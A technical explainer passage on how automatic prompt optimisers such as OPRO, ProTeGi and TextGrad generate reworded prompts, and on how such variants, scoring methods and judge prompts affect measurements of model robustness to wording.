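# Prompts from automatic optimisers such as OPRO and TextGrad as tests of model robustness

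## How wording changes a model's score, and how this is measured

A prompt is the text that sets a large language model a task. Automatic prompt optimisers are programs that search for prompts that get higher scores. One language model writes candidate prompts, the same model or another answers questions using each one, and the scores or errors guide the next round. Well-known examples include OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, and TextGrad, which uses written criticism of a prompt's results to rewrite it. A run of either produces many differently worded prompts for the same task. These prompts might also be useful for testing whether a model does the task equally well however the request is worded.

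*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the OPRO paper, shows why robustness to wording is worth testing. It reports how Google's PaLM 2-L model scored on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, with three short instructions. The model solved 71.8% of the problems with "Let's think step by step." and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together." With "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", which roughly combines the other two, it solved 49.4%.

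Luck in the choice of questions can't explain the 22.4-point gap. It amounts to roughly 295 of the test's 1,319 problems, and the standard error of such a difference is under 2 points. Randomness in the model's output isn't the cause either, because the researchers ran the model at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next word.

The set-up was unusual by today's standards, though. This version of PaLM 2-L had no training in following instructions, so the researchers placed each sentence at the start of the model's answer and had the model continue from there. The effect of a wording also depended on the model. On PaLM 2-L, "Let's think step by step." scored 13 points higher than a longer step-by-step line from earlier work (71.8 against 58.8). On text-bison, a related model with instruction training, it scored about one point lower (64.4 against 65.6).

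### Terms and summary statistics

The three sentences are *prompt variants*, which are differently worded instructions meant to set the same task. *Prompt sensitivity* is how much a model's score changes when its instructions are reworded but the task stays the same. The *scorer model*, here PaLM 2-L, answers the questions, and the *optimiser model* writes new candidate prompts.

A score's meaning depends on which questions produced it, so the sets of questions also need names. An *optimisation set* contains the questions whose scores or errors guide the rewriting of prompts. A *validation set* contains separate questions for choosing among finished candidates. A *held-out test set* contains questions used only for the final score. For GSM8K, Yang and colleagues optimised prompts on about 260 of the 7,473 training problems (3.5%) and reported final scores on the 1,319 test problems.

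Now suppose a tester runs K prompt variants on one scorer model with the same N questions. Write y(i,k) = 1 if the model gets question i right under prompt k, and 0 if it doesn't. The accuracy of prompt k is then a(k) = [y(1,k) + … + y(N,k)] / N. Four numbers summarise the K accuracies:

| Statistic | Formula | The three GSM8K instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | [a(1) + … + a(K)] / K | (71.8 + 60.5 + 49.4) / 3 = 60.6% |
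| Maximum | largest a(k) | 71.8% |
| Minimum | smallest a(k) | 49.4% |
| Spread | maximum − minimum | 71.8 − 49.4 = 22.4 points |

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) argued in *State of What Art?* that whether to report a model's maximum or mean score across wordings depends on what the tester wants to know. A developer building a tool to judge the tone of news articles, for example, will use one fixed instruction for every article and can choose the best wording in advance. The maximum is then the relevant score, provided the chosen wording also does well on fresh questions. A company releasing a general model can't control how people phrase their prompts, so the mean describes the performance they'll get. Mizrahi and colleagues think developers should report the mean as standard when they present a new model.

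The minimum is the lowest score a user could get with any wording in the set, and the spread shows how much the score depends on the choice of wording. For platforms that offer many tasks and show their prompts to users, Mizrahi and colleagues also proposed a combined score, the maximum multiplied by 1 − (maximum − mean). For the three GSM8K instructions, this is 0.718 × (1 − 0.112), or 0.64. The combined score rewards a high maximum and penalises a mean well below it.

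Which model looks best can depend on whether mean or maximum scores across prompts are compared. Mizrahi and colleagues evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks, with about 6.5 million test instances, using large sets of instructions that GPT-3.5-Turbo had paraphrased from each task's original prompt. On a rhyming task, the open models Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest maximum score, at 0.74, but their means were 0.17 and 0.15. Either could be a sensible choice for a fixed rhyming application, but not for one that has to cope with the varied wording of ordinary users.

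Even tiny edits changed scores. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one Flan-T5 model's score by 28 points on average and raised a larger one's by 46. In 15 of 25 tasks, the researchers found two paraphrases under which the models ranked in mostly opposite orders. That last result should be discounted somewhat because they tested each paraphrase on only 100 questions, which gives a standard error of about 5 points for a score near 50%. The pair that disagrees most among some 200 paraphrases is also necessarily an extreme case.

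The spread between the best and worst prompts' accuracies also depends on how many prompts are tested, because adding a prompt can widen it but never narrow it. If accuracies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected spread is about 5 points with three prompts, 10 with a dozen and 15 with a hundred. The spread from an optimisation run with hundreds of candidates is therefore not directly comparable to the spread from twelve handwritten prompts. The mean and standard deviation don't change systematically as prompts are added, which is one reason some researchers prefer the standard deviation to the spread.

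All of these statistics can also miss sensitivity altogether. For example, a model might answer only the first five of ten questions correctly under one prompt, and only the last five under another. Both accuracies are 50%, so the spread is zero, even though every answer changed from right to wrong or back. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, introduced PromptSensiScore to measure this. For each question, it averages the absolute difference in correctness over every pair of prompts, and then it averages the results over all questions. In this example the score is 1, the worst possible value. Zhuo and colleagues treat anything below 0.1 as high robustness.

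*POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) introduces an index of the same name that does not depend on whether answers are correct. It measures how much the per-token log-probability of a model's answer to one prompt changes when another prompt with the same intent replaces the original. The index therefore works on open-ended tasks with no right answer, but only if the tester can see the model's token probabilities. Across eight open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, template changes caused by far the largest shifts on multiple-choice questions, while paraphrases caused the largest shifts on open-ended requests for most of the models. Adding even one worked example to the prompt almost always reduced sensitivity.

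### How much of it comes from the scoring

A model may score low under some wording because it got the answer wrong or because the marking failed to recognise a right one. Mizrahi and colleagues counted answers to BIG-bench tasks as correct only on an exact string match, a rule they called somewhat strict. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this kind of marking accounts for much of the sensitivity to wording reported in earlier studies.

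They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, which GPT-4o had paraphrased from the originals. Four were open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Where they could, they marked the results both by rule, which is the traditional method, and with a *judge*. The rule for multiple choice was log-likelihood scoring, which takes the option the model rates as the most probable continuation instead of reading a written answer. The rule for free text was to extract the answer and match it to a reference, so that "Fifty years" earns half marks against "50 years". A judge is a language model that is given the question and compares the model's answer with the reference answer to decide whether they agree.

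On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the open model Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% across the 12 templates under rule-based marking, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was half a point, and model rankings were also more consistent across templates. The middle columns below give the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means that the models rank in the same order under every template. The last column comes from human annotators, who marked 50 questions per benchmark, each answered by one model under all 12 templates.

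| Benchmark | Rank agreement, marking by rule | Rank agreement, marking by judge | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The correlations on the three multiple-choice benchmarks are for the four open models, while the MATH row covers all seven. MATH is the exception. The judge brought no improvement there because the rule-based marker already simplifies algebra and checks whether two expressions are equivalent. The problem is therefore crude rules, not rule-based marking in general. The judge also helped with an older model. When Hua and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 2023, the judge cut its standard deviation from 14 points to under 2, so improvements in newer models do not explain the result.

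This is strong evidence about averages. It is much weaker as a case that wording has stopped mattering, and the last column shows why. Over all six benchmarks, only 73% of questions kept the same result under every template, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, barely half did. Hua and colleagues read 73% as high. But it also means that for about one question in four, some templates produced a right answer and others a wrong one, and the overall score hardly moved because the gains and losses cancelled. (The MATH figure probably overstates the effect of wording, since the templates there came with different worked examples as well.)

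GSM8K answers are numbers, which a rule can check fairly well, so marking errors are a less likely explanation for the 22.4-point difference between the three instructions than they would be on ARC-Challenge. They are still possible, because a model without instruction training may keep writing after its answer, which can cause a simple parser to misread it.

In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) later gave firmer figures for the question-level changes. They kept the instruction fixed and reworded the questions, using only rewordings that two judge models had accepted as equivalent. They tested more than 20 models, typically with seven to ten wordings per question, and measured the share of questions that a model got right under some wordings and wrong under others. Adding more wordings can raise this share but not lower it. The median share was 20–24%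 on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BFCL (a test of calling software tools), 37% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and 55% on TruthfulQA.

Some of that variation is ordinary randomness. To measure how much, Faghih and colleagues compared pairs of answers to the same wording with pairs of answers to different wordings, at the same sampling temperature. Different wordings produced more disagreement in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, answers disagreed 17.2% of the time across different wordings and 6.6% of the time with the same wording. The broad ranking of models barely changed between the original wording and the average over all wordings, consistent with the stable averages that Hua and colleagues found. Individual answers can therefore change with the wording while the ranking stays much the same, and reporting only one of these findings would mislead some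 readers.

### Rewording the answers and the judge

Scores can also depend on the wording of the answer options. When a multiple-choice test is scored by log-likelihood, a model may rate a correct option as improbable merely because the phrase was rare in its training data. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, isolated this effect by training one set of models on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text, so that both had seen the same facts. The English models still scored higher under standard scoring, with a lead of 2.7 to 3.8 points on MMLU, depending on model size.

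The proposed remedy, ParaEval, gives every answer option, right or wrong, up to five extra phrasings and scores the option by its most probable phrasing. This cut the MMLU gap to about half a point. A second control compared a model trained on the original English text with one trained on text translated into Spanish and back. ParaEval shrank the gap between them on ARC-Easy from 2.3 points to 0.1. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it overcorrected, turning a 4.4-point lead for the model trained on the original text into a 1.3-point lead for the other.

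ParaEval uses the maximum over phrasings because Janeiro and colleagues want to find out whether the model has the fact in any form. They note that an average over the phrasings would measure robustness instead. A tester interested in prompt sensitivity could use the maximum over phrasings of the answer options, to remove one source of unwanted variation from the marking, while still averaging over the instructions.

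The judge remedy has its own problem, because a judge is also a language model with a prompt. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) took existing judge prompts, had Claude 3 Opus write four rewordings of each, and checked with human readers that all of them set the same task. They then ran five judge models over 12 datasets, 825 conditions in total, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Repeated runs of one unchanged judge prompt agreed at 0.89. Agreement across the reworded prompts fell steeply, to 0.24 in the paper's text or an average of 0.40 in its breakdown by type of judgement. Human annotators given the same reworded instructions agreed at 0.80.

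The effect of the judge prompt varied by task. When the judges marked four models' answers on SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test, models changed rank in 43.3% of comparisons between judge prompts. On one dialogue task, no ranks changed. With 100 examples per task, models of similar quality swap ranks rather easily. The correlation between judge scores and human ratings differed by at most 0.02 between prompts.

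This weakens the findings of *Flaw or Artifact?* but does not overturn them. Hua and colleagues asked their judge only whether each answer matched a reference answer, a narrower decision than the five-point correctness scale that Subasic and colleagues tested, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of human annotators. They also used the same judge prompt for all 12 templates, apart from small adjustments per benchmark. A quirk in a fixed judge prompt will mostly affect every prompt variant alike, shifting the overall level of the scores more than their spread. But two laboratories that word their judge prompts differently may report different accuracies for the same answers, so a sensitivity study ought to publish its judge prompt and, if possible, repeat the marking with a second wording.

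### Where the variants come from

Each of these measurements needs a set of prompt variants, which is hard to produce in practice. People write the most natural variants, but slowly. Zhuo and colleagues used 12 handwritten prompts per dataset in their main experiments, which is enough to estimate the mean score but rather few for estimating the tails of the distribution.

Using a model to write paraphrases is quicker. Mizrahi and colleagues generated paraphrases with GPT-3.5-Turbo and checked them by hand, accepting 90% on one benchmark and 84% on another. This left about 240 usable paraphrases per task on the first and 175 on the second. Including the rejected ones made almost no difference to the model rankings. However, generated paraphrases may not resemble what people type. Faghih and colleagues concede that theirs only approximate real users' phrasing.

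In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in several ways and recorded the drop from the original score to the score on the worst alteration of each kind. Paraphrases by GPT-4o lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.38 points, while word-level changes such as typos lowered it by 6.49. Claude may cope well with paraphrase, or a paraphrasing model may tidy the language and make the questions easier. If so, the tidying can't help every model equally, since GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 5.66 points on the same paraphrases and 9.32 on the word-level changes.

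Format changes are the easiest prompt variations to produce, because a script can add quotation marks or line breaks without changing any words. They expose real weaknesses. Padding of this kind lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points, and across all types of alteration, a single change was enough to alter the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. But testing a model with added punctuation shows little about how it handles a reworded request.

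OPRO's default run has 200 steps with up to eight new instructions in each, so one run can produce up to 1,600 scored prompts. Anyone who has tuned a prompt this way already has this collection without extra work. However, the prompts may differ in meaning, because Yang and colleagues tell the optimiser model to write a text that differs from the earlier ones and scores as high as possible, but don't require it to keep the meaning.

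## How OPRO writes new prompts from past scores

OPRO improves an instruction by trial and error. It records every instruction tried so far with its score, shows the best ones to a language model, and asks for a better one. Yang and colleagues first applied the method to fitting straight lines and planning short routes between cities, because it works on anything that a program can score. For prompts, the score is the scorer model's accuracy on the optimisation set.

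### One step of the loop

At each step, the optimiser model receives a text called the *meta-prompt*. It starts with the 20 best instructions found so far, listed from worst to best, each with its score rounded to a whole number. It then gives three questions picked at random from the training set, with their correct answers and a placeholder showing where the new instruction will go. It ends with a request for an instruction that differs from those listed and scores as high as possible.

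The program sends the same meta-prompt to the optimiser model eight times. At the default temperature of 1.0, the choice of words is partly random, so the eight replies usually differ. The scorer model then answers the whole optimisation set at temperature zero under each new instruction. The program adds the instructions and their scores to the record, which, in order, is the run's *trajectory*. A run starts from a *seed prompt*, which can be an empty string, and lasts 200 steps by default.

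```
trajectory = [(seed prompt, its score)]

repeat 200 times:
    best = the 20 highest-scoring entries, lowest score first
    samples = 3 random training questions with their answers
    meta_prompt = best + samples + request for a new, better text
    batch = []
    repeat 8 times:
        candidate = optimiser_model(meta_prompt, temperature 1.0)
        score = scorer_model's accuracy with candidate
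                on the optimisation set, temperature 0
        add (candidate, score) to batch
    add batch to trajectory

return the highest-scoring prompt in trajectory
```

The eight calls in a step can't use one another's results, because OPRO updates the trajectory only after scoring the whole batch. An instruction outside the top 20 stays in the trajectory but no longer influences the search.

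Nearly all of OPRO's model calls go to scoring prompts. A full run on GSM8K needs 1,600 replies from the optimiser model and, with about 260 questions in the optimisation set, some 416,000 answers from the scorer model. Later researchers often run a much smaller search. *ORPP* (2025), a paper on a method for writing role-play prompts, includes OPRO as a baseline with 10 rounds of eight candidates and 200 questions, which comes to 80 prompts and 16,000 answers. A paper that reports "OPRO prompts" may therefore have drawn them from a set of 80 or of 1,600.

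### The GSM8K run

In the paper's main example, the scorer model is PaLM 2-L and the optimiser model is PaLM 2-L-IT, a version of the same model with instruction training. Yang and colleagues list these landmarks from the run:

| Step | Instruction | Accuracy on the optimisation set |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | "Let's solve the problem" | 60.5% |
| 2 | "Let's think carefully about the problem and solve it together." | 63.2% |
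| 4 | "Let's break it down!" | 71.3% |
| 5 | "Let's calculate our way to the solution!" | 73.9% |
| 6 | "Let's do the math!" | 78.2% |
| 107 | "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | 80.2% |

Almost all of the gain came in the first six steps, from at most 48 new instructions. The next hundred steps added two points, or about five questions out of 260, which is too few to show that the later instruction is better. The gap is clearer on the test set, where "Let's do the math!" scored 76.3% and "Take a deep breath..." scored 80.2%, a difference of about 51 problems out of 1,319. The long search probably found a better prompt, though the 80.2% slightly overstates its accuracy, because the paper's results table reports the instruction that scored highest on the test set.

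The average accuracy of each step's eight instructions rose in jumps. According to Yang and colleagues, a jump usually comes several steps after a much better instruction is found. The optimiser model writes similar instructions, which gradually replace weaker ones in the top 20. Once the meta-prompt contains only good examples, all eight new instructions tend to improve.

This also explains why accuracies within a step generally vary less as a run goes on. Early batches come from a list of good and bad instructions, while late batches come from a list of 20 strong ones that may already be similar.

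Instructions can grow longer during a run, as they did in a second run with text-bison as the scorer model and an empty seed prompt. The empty prompt scored 57.1% on the optimisation set. By step 2, the optimiser model had written "Solve the following problems using the given information." (59.8%), and by step 4 it had written a two-sentence prompt about setting up an equation (67.0%). At step 29 it produced a chatty paragraph (70.1%) that begins "I'm always down for solving a math word problem together" and mentions optional diagrams and time for checking the work.

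### What shapes the set of prompts

OPRO was designed to differ from an earlier method, APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), by letting the optimiser model change an instruction's meaning. In APE, a language model writes variants of a good instruction that keep its meaning. In OPRO, the three sample questions are often the only description of the task that the optimiser model gets. A new instruction can differ from the seed prompt by any amount and stay in the top 20 as long as its score is high enough.

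Some runs produce near-paraphrases because the optimiser model builds on earlier instructions that scored well. One task in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, is to work out when a person could have visited a place. Instructions from steps 2, 18 and 41 of a run on this task all describe much the same method: find the times when nobody saw the person elsewhere and the place was open. They scored 42%, 54% and 72%. The optimisation set had only about 50 questions, so each score has a standard error of 6 or 7 points, but a rise of 30 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

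The style of the instructions depends heavily on the optimiser model. The table shows the best GSM8K instruction that each optimiser model wrote for PaLM 2-L. It also shows the scores of the best instructions that the same models wrote when text-bison was the scorer model. For comparison, "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8% on PaLM 2-L and 64.4% on text-bison.

| Optimiser model | Best instruction for PaLM 2-L | Test accuracy, PaLM 2-L | Test accuracy, text-bison |
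|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L-IT | "Take a deep breath..." | 80.2% | 64.4% |
| PaLM 2-L | "Break this down." | 79.9% | not reported |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | "A little bit of arithmetic and a logical approach..." | 78.5% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4 | "Let's combine our numerical command and clear thinking..." | 74.5% | 62.7% |
| text-bison | not reported | not reported | 68.5% |

The GPT models wrote long, detailed instructions, even though their version of the meta-prompt included a request for concise ones and PaLM 2-L-IT's did not. The length therefore seems to come from the models rather than the meta-prompt. GPT-4's best instruction also scored lowest with both scorer models, and on text-bison it scored below the plain step-by-step line. In these runs at least, a more capable optimiser model didn't always produce a better prompt.

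The position of the instruction matters too. OPRO can place it before the question, after the question or, as with PaLM 2-L, at the start of the answer. When PaLM 2-L was also the optimiser, with an empty string and "The answer is" as seed prompts, it wrote other phrases that could open an answer. On the optimisation set, "The answer is" scored 33.3%, "Here you go:" scored 61.3% and "Let's do it:" scored 75.1%.

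GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote prompts that suited this position less well. Starting from an empty string on BIG-Bench Hard, it often wrote commands or questions, which are odd ways to begin an answer. It wrote mostly statements when it started from "Let's solve the problem.", and many of these began with "Let's". The seed prompt can therefore affect the wording of prompts throughout a run, even when their meaning has changed a lot.

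### Which parts of the loop matter

Yang and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that change one part of a method to see what that part contributes. Most used text-bison as the scorer and PaLM 2-L as the optimiser, on GSM8K and on a BIG-Bench Hard task of judging whether sentences about sport are plausible. They repeated each run three times.

"Large Language Models as Optimizers" tested five temperatures for the optimiser model, from 0 to 2.0, and found that the default of 1.0 worked best. At 0 and 0.5, the model often returned the same instruction for tens of steps, so a long run at low temperature may contain few distinct prompts. At 1.5 and 2.0, new instructions drew less on earlier ones, and scores no longer rose steadily.

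The effect of the seed prompt depended on the scorer model. With text-bison, three different seed prompts led to instructions with similar accuracy and phrasing. With PaLM 2-L, runs that started from "Let's think step by step." stayed more accurate than those that started from "Let's solve the problem." or an empty string. The empty string did worst over the first 30 steps. Good phrases appeared early in that run, but the weak instructions around them stayed in the meta-prompt for a long time.

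The contents of the meta-prompt also made a difference:

- **Order:** listing past instructions from worst to best gave higher final accuracy, and gave it sooner, than the reverse order or a random one. Yang and colleagues suspect that text near the end of the meta-prompt has more influence on the reply.
- **Scores:** showing the accuracies worked better than showing the ranked instructions alone.
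- **Sample questions:** removing them hurt, but ten were no better than three.
- **Batch size:** with the total number of instructions held fixed, eight per step did best overall among 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.

To test whether the loop is needed, Yang and colleagues had PaLM 2-L-IT write 50 instructions in a single step, giving it the seed prompt and its score but no further feedback. On GSM8K, none of the 50 beat the seed prompt, "Let's solve the problem", which scored 64.4% on the optimisation set in this comparison and 60.8% on the test set. After about the same number of instructions, the loop had produced "Let's do the math!", which scored 78.2% and 76.3% on the same two sets.

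The loop's advantage was smaller on the sports task. The best of the 50 instructions scored 80.0% on the test questions, against 84.5% for an instruction that the loop found at step 4, a difference of nine questions out of around 200. The GSM8K result is therefore much stronger evidence that past scores help, although it comes from only one seed prompt and one pair of models.

A score measures how well an instruction did but does not show the optimiser model where it failed. Yang and colleagues tried to supply that information by replacing the random sample questions with ones that earlier instructions had got wrong, but the results were about the same. They concluded that wrong answers alone did not help the optimiser model work out the cause of the errors, and suggested richer feedback as a next step.

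Instructions tuned on GSM8K also raised scores on two other sets of mathematics questions, MultiArith, which contains arithmetic word problems, and AQuA. With "Take a deep breath...", PaLM 2-L scored 95.3% on MultiArith, against 87.5% with the best of four untuned prompts, and 54.3% against 48.4% on AQuA. With a tuned instruction, text-bison scored 96.8% against 93.7% on MultiArith and 37.8% against 33.5% on AQuA.

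The gains therefore extend beyond GSM8K, the benchmark used for tuning. Text-bison's tuned instruction only matched "Let's think step by step." on GSM8K but beat it on both of the other benchmarks. However, each instruction ran on the scorer model OPRO had tuned it for, so these results don't show whether a prompt tuned for one model would also help a different one.

### Weaker and stronger optimiser models

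The loop depends on an optimiser model that can spot what the better instructions have in common. Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024), in *Revisiting OPRO*, asked what happens when it can't. They ran OPRO on GSM8K for 100 steps with five models, each acting as both optimiser and scorer, and compared the result with two standard prompts, "Let's think step by step" alone and the same line with two worked examples.

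| Model | Step-by-step line | Line plus two examples | OPRO | OPRO's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-2-7b | 24.3% | 24.9% | 29.8% | "The correlation is present" |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 38.1% | 32.1% | "Using the provided information, we can find the solution" |
| LLaMa-2-13b | 32.8% | 37.2% | 31.2% | "Let's think about" |
| LLaMa-2-70b | 39.4% | 48.7% | 28.0% | "The correlation is present" |
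| Gemini-Pro | 71.3% | 69.7% | 76.9% | "To attain the utmost precision in solving..." |

OPRO's prompts did worse than a simple step-by-step instruction on three of the four open models. The exception, LLaMa-2-7b, gained 5.5 points from a phrase that has nothing to do with arithmetic. With the same phrase, LLaMa-2-70b scored 11 points lower than with the step-by-step instruction. These runs produced differently worded prompts, but a tester would struggle to defend some as reasonable ways to set the task.

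Each model in the table served as both optimiser and scorer, so a poor result could come from weak prompt writing or from a scorer that responds badly to prompts. In one attempt to separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues kept LLaMa-2-13b as the optimiser and replaced the scorer with Gemini-Pro. They report that accuracy rose by only about 5 points. Gemini-Pro is a much stronger scorer, so the small gain suggests that prompt writing was at least part of the problem.

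The optimiser model is sensitive to wording too. Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT write three variations on OPRO's meta-prompt, the request it sends to the optimiser model, and ran all four versions with LLaMa-2-13b. The original led to the 31.2% in the table, and the others to 22.8%, 17.6% and 10.4%. The instruction that scored 17.6% was "Congratulations! You're a math genius!" The variations also contained different example texts and scores, so the wording wasn't the only change. Still, two testers who phrase the meta-prompt differently could end up with very different sets of prompts.

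Hazman, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation*, found similar problems with newer small models and longer prompts. They gave OPRO detailed handwritten templates for four specialised tasks, including biomedical questions and hate-speech detection, and had models of 3 to 9 billion parameters optimise their own prompts. Test scores fell in 9 of 12 combinations of task and model. In the worst case, Gemma 2 9B's score on hate-speech detection fell from 83% to zero because the new prompt had replaced the two permitted labels with "Positive" and "Negative".

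That collapse is odd, since OPRO's record includes the seed prompt, and a prompt that scores zero should never replace it. Hazman and colleagues had cut the scoring to 10 random questions per step to save computation. A score from 10 questions has a standard error of up to 16 points, so the small sample may have contributed to the collapse along with the small models. When they ran OPRO on Qwen2.5 32B, accuracy on financial questions rose from 37.0% to 69.4%, and the F1 score on a related task with tables from 37.0 to 63.2. Hate-speech detection barely changed, and accuracy on the biomedical questions fell from 70.4% to 56.1%.

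A fuller test with mid-sized models gave steadier results. In *CAPO*, Zehle, Schlager and colleagues (2025) ran OPRO as a baseline for their own optimiser, with 300 questions for tuning, 500 for testing and three repetitions. Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B each wrote their own prompts for five tasks. Average test accuracy rose in all 15 combinations of model and task, although several gains were under a point. Averaged over the five tasks, accuracy rose by 4.2 points for Llama, 4.4 for Qwen and 8.7 for Mistral.

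Given these results, "small" is a misleading label for the models that fail. LLaMa-2-70b did badly in 2024, but a model with about a third as many parameters did well a year later. Training seems to matter more than size, though Zehle and colleagues also gave their models a written task description and started from instructions that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written. They counted only exact matches as correct, so some of the improvement may come from better answer formatting.

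Better optimiser models may also produce a different kind of trajectory. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 15 models search for solutions to eight problems. Two of these involved rewriting prompts for GPT-4o-mini, one for summarising dialogues and one for simplifying text. Each run used an evolutionary search, in which the model rewrote a few of the best earlier candidates to produce 10 new ones in each of 30 rounds. They measured distance in meaning between prompts by converting each prompt into a vector and comparing the vectors' directions.

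Across all eight problems, the successful models made frequent small improvements and gradually narrowed their search to candidates with similar meanings. Weaker models drifted between candidates with very different meanings, with occasional breakthroughs and long periods without progress. Producing more novel candidates did not predict a better final result. The rate at which new candidates beat the ones they came from predicted the final result much better than the model's initial ability at the task did.

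If OPRO behaves the same way, a strong optimiser model will tend to produce many close variants of a good prompt, and a weak one will produce a more scattered set. That would fit the shrinking variation in accuracy on GSM8K. But the evidence is weaker for prompts than for the other problems. When the researchers mixed in candidates from a weaker model, results fell sharply on route planning and bin packing but less consistently on prompt optimisation. The 15 models also include nothing newer than 2025 releases such as Magistral Small.

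Most experiments with newer optimiser models use search methods other than OPRO's. *Revisiting Prompt Optimization with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a tree search to compare four models on extracting events from text. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 brought scorer models to their best performance more efficiently than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 did, and DeepSeek-R1 often wrote shorter prompts. In *GAAPO* (2025), which uses a genetic search, o1, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B all outperformed GPT-4o-mini as prompt writers.

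Strong scorer models still gain from rewritten prompts. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) reports results with GPT-5 as the optimiser and GPT-4.1 as the scorer. A recent method, Agentic Context Engineering, raised GPT-4.1's score from 55.4 to 66.6 on HotPotQA, a test of combining facts from several texts, and from 54.1 to 61.6 on LiveBench-Math. None of these experiments used OPRO's own loop, so they support the general idea that better models write better prompts but don't show how much OPRO would gain.

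## How TextGrad and GEPA rewrite prompts from written criticism

Some optimisers provide an explanation of the errors, which OPRO's scores do not. A language model reads some of the scorer model's answers and writes criticism of the prompt, then another call rewrites the prompt to address the criticism. Researchers call the criticism a *textual gradient*, after the numerical gradients that guide the training of neural networks.

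*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of rewriting prompts from written criticism, with a method called ProTeGi. The program runs the current prompt on 64 training examples and splits the errors into groups of four. For each group, a language model writes four criticisms, each describing a flaw in the prompt that could have caused those errors. The model then edits the prompt once per criticism and writes two paraphrases of each edited version. The program draws eight of the resulting prompts at random, tests them on small samples of questions and keeps the best four. It then repeats the process on each of those four, and a full run has six such steps.

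ProTeGi's paraphrases make it unusually useful for testing robustness, because it explicitly instructs the model to change the words and keep the meaning. Neither TextGrad nor GEPA has such a step. But ProTeGi's own scores are too rough for a sensitivity study, because it runs only 12 to 50 evaluations per prompt on average, and even 50 give a standard error of up to 7 points. A tester would have to score the prompts again on a common set of questions.

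On four classification tasks with GPT-3.5-Turbo, ProTeGi's prompts beat the seed prompts by 15.3% on average, and beat those from a search without criticism by 3.9%. The 3.9% gain measures the value of criticism, but it is small for test sets of 150 questions, even averaged over three trials.

### TextGrad on a system with two calls

TextGrad, from Stanford University, extends the idea from prompts to any text that a program can evaluate, including computer code, molecules and radiotherapy plans. A preprint appeared in 2024 and *Nature* published the work in 2025. In the preprint, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, explain the method with two language-model calls, one that answers a question and one that evaluates the answer:

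```
answer     = LLM(prompt + question)
evaluation = LLM(evaluation instruction + answer)
```

Improving the prompt takes three more calls:

```
∂evaluation/∂answer = ∇(answer, evaluation)
∂evaluation/∂prompt = ∇(prompt, answer, ∂evaluation/∂answer)
new prompt          = TGD.step(prompt, ∂evaluation/∂prompt)
```

The symbol ∇ stands for a request for criticism. In the first line, a model reads the answer and its evaluation and explains how the answer could be better. In the second, a model reads the prompt, the answer and that criticism, and explains how the *prompt* should change to produce a better answer. This second explanation is the textual gradient. Each step of textual gradient descent (TGD) is a request to rewrite the prompt using the criticism. The critic's instructions forbid it to propose a new version.

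In one of the paper's examples, from an object-counting task, the question is how many vegetables there are, given three yams and one each of six others. The scorer model's answer mentioned the three yams but gave the total as seven instead of nine. The critic's feedback was that the prompt should include instructions to state each quantity and the sum, and to verify each step. The finished prompt for this task similarly instructs the model to list each item with its quantity, add up the list and double-check the count. With it, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%.

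Criticism can also be irrelevant to the task. In another example, the scorer model correctly counted eight animals. The critic had instructions to leave alone anything that already worked well, but it recommended a shorter answer so that the program checking the answers would run faster. A rewriting model that followed this advice would change the prompt for a reason unrelated to counting.

### Why the gradient is a metaphor

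Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe gradients as a metaphor for written feedback, and the comparison with calculus shows how loose it is. In numerical training, the basic update is

```
new θ = θ − ∂L/∂θ
```

where θ is a parameter of the model and L is the error. The gradient ∂L/∂θ is a number that follows exactly from the data in the batch, and a small enough step against it reduces the error on that batch. TextGrad has no equivalent of subtraction. The critic guesses what caused an error and may guess differently on a second call, and the rewriting model may change one phrase or the whole prompt. With several questions in a batch, calculus adds the gradients together, whereas TextGrad pastes the criticisms one after another into a single request.

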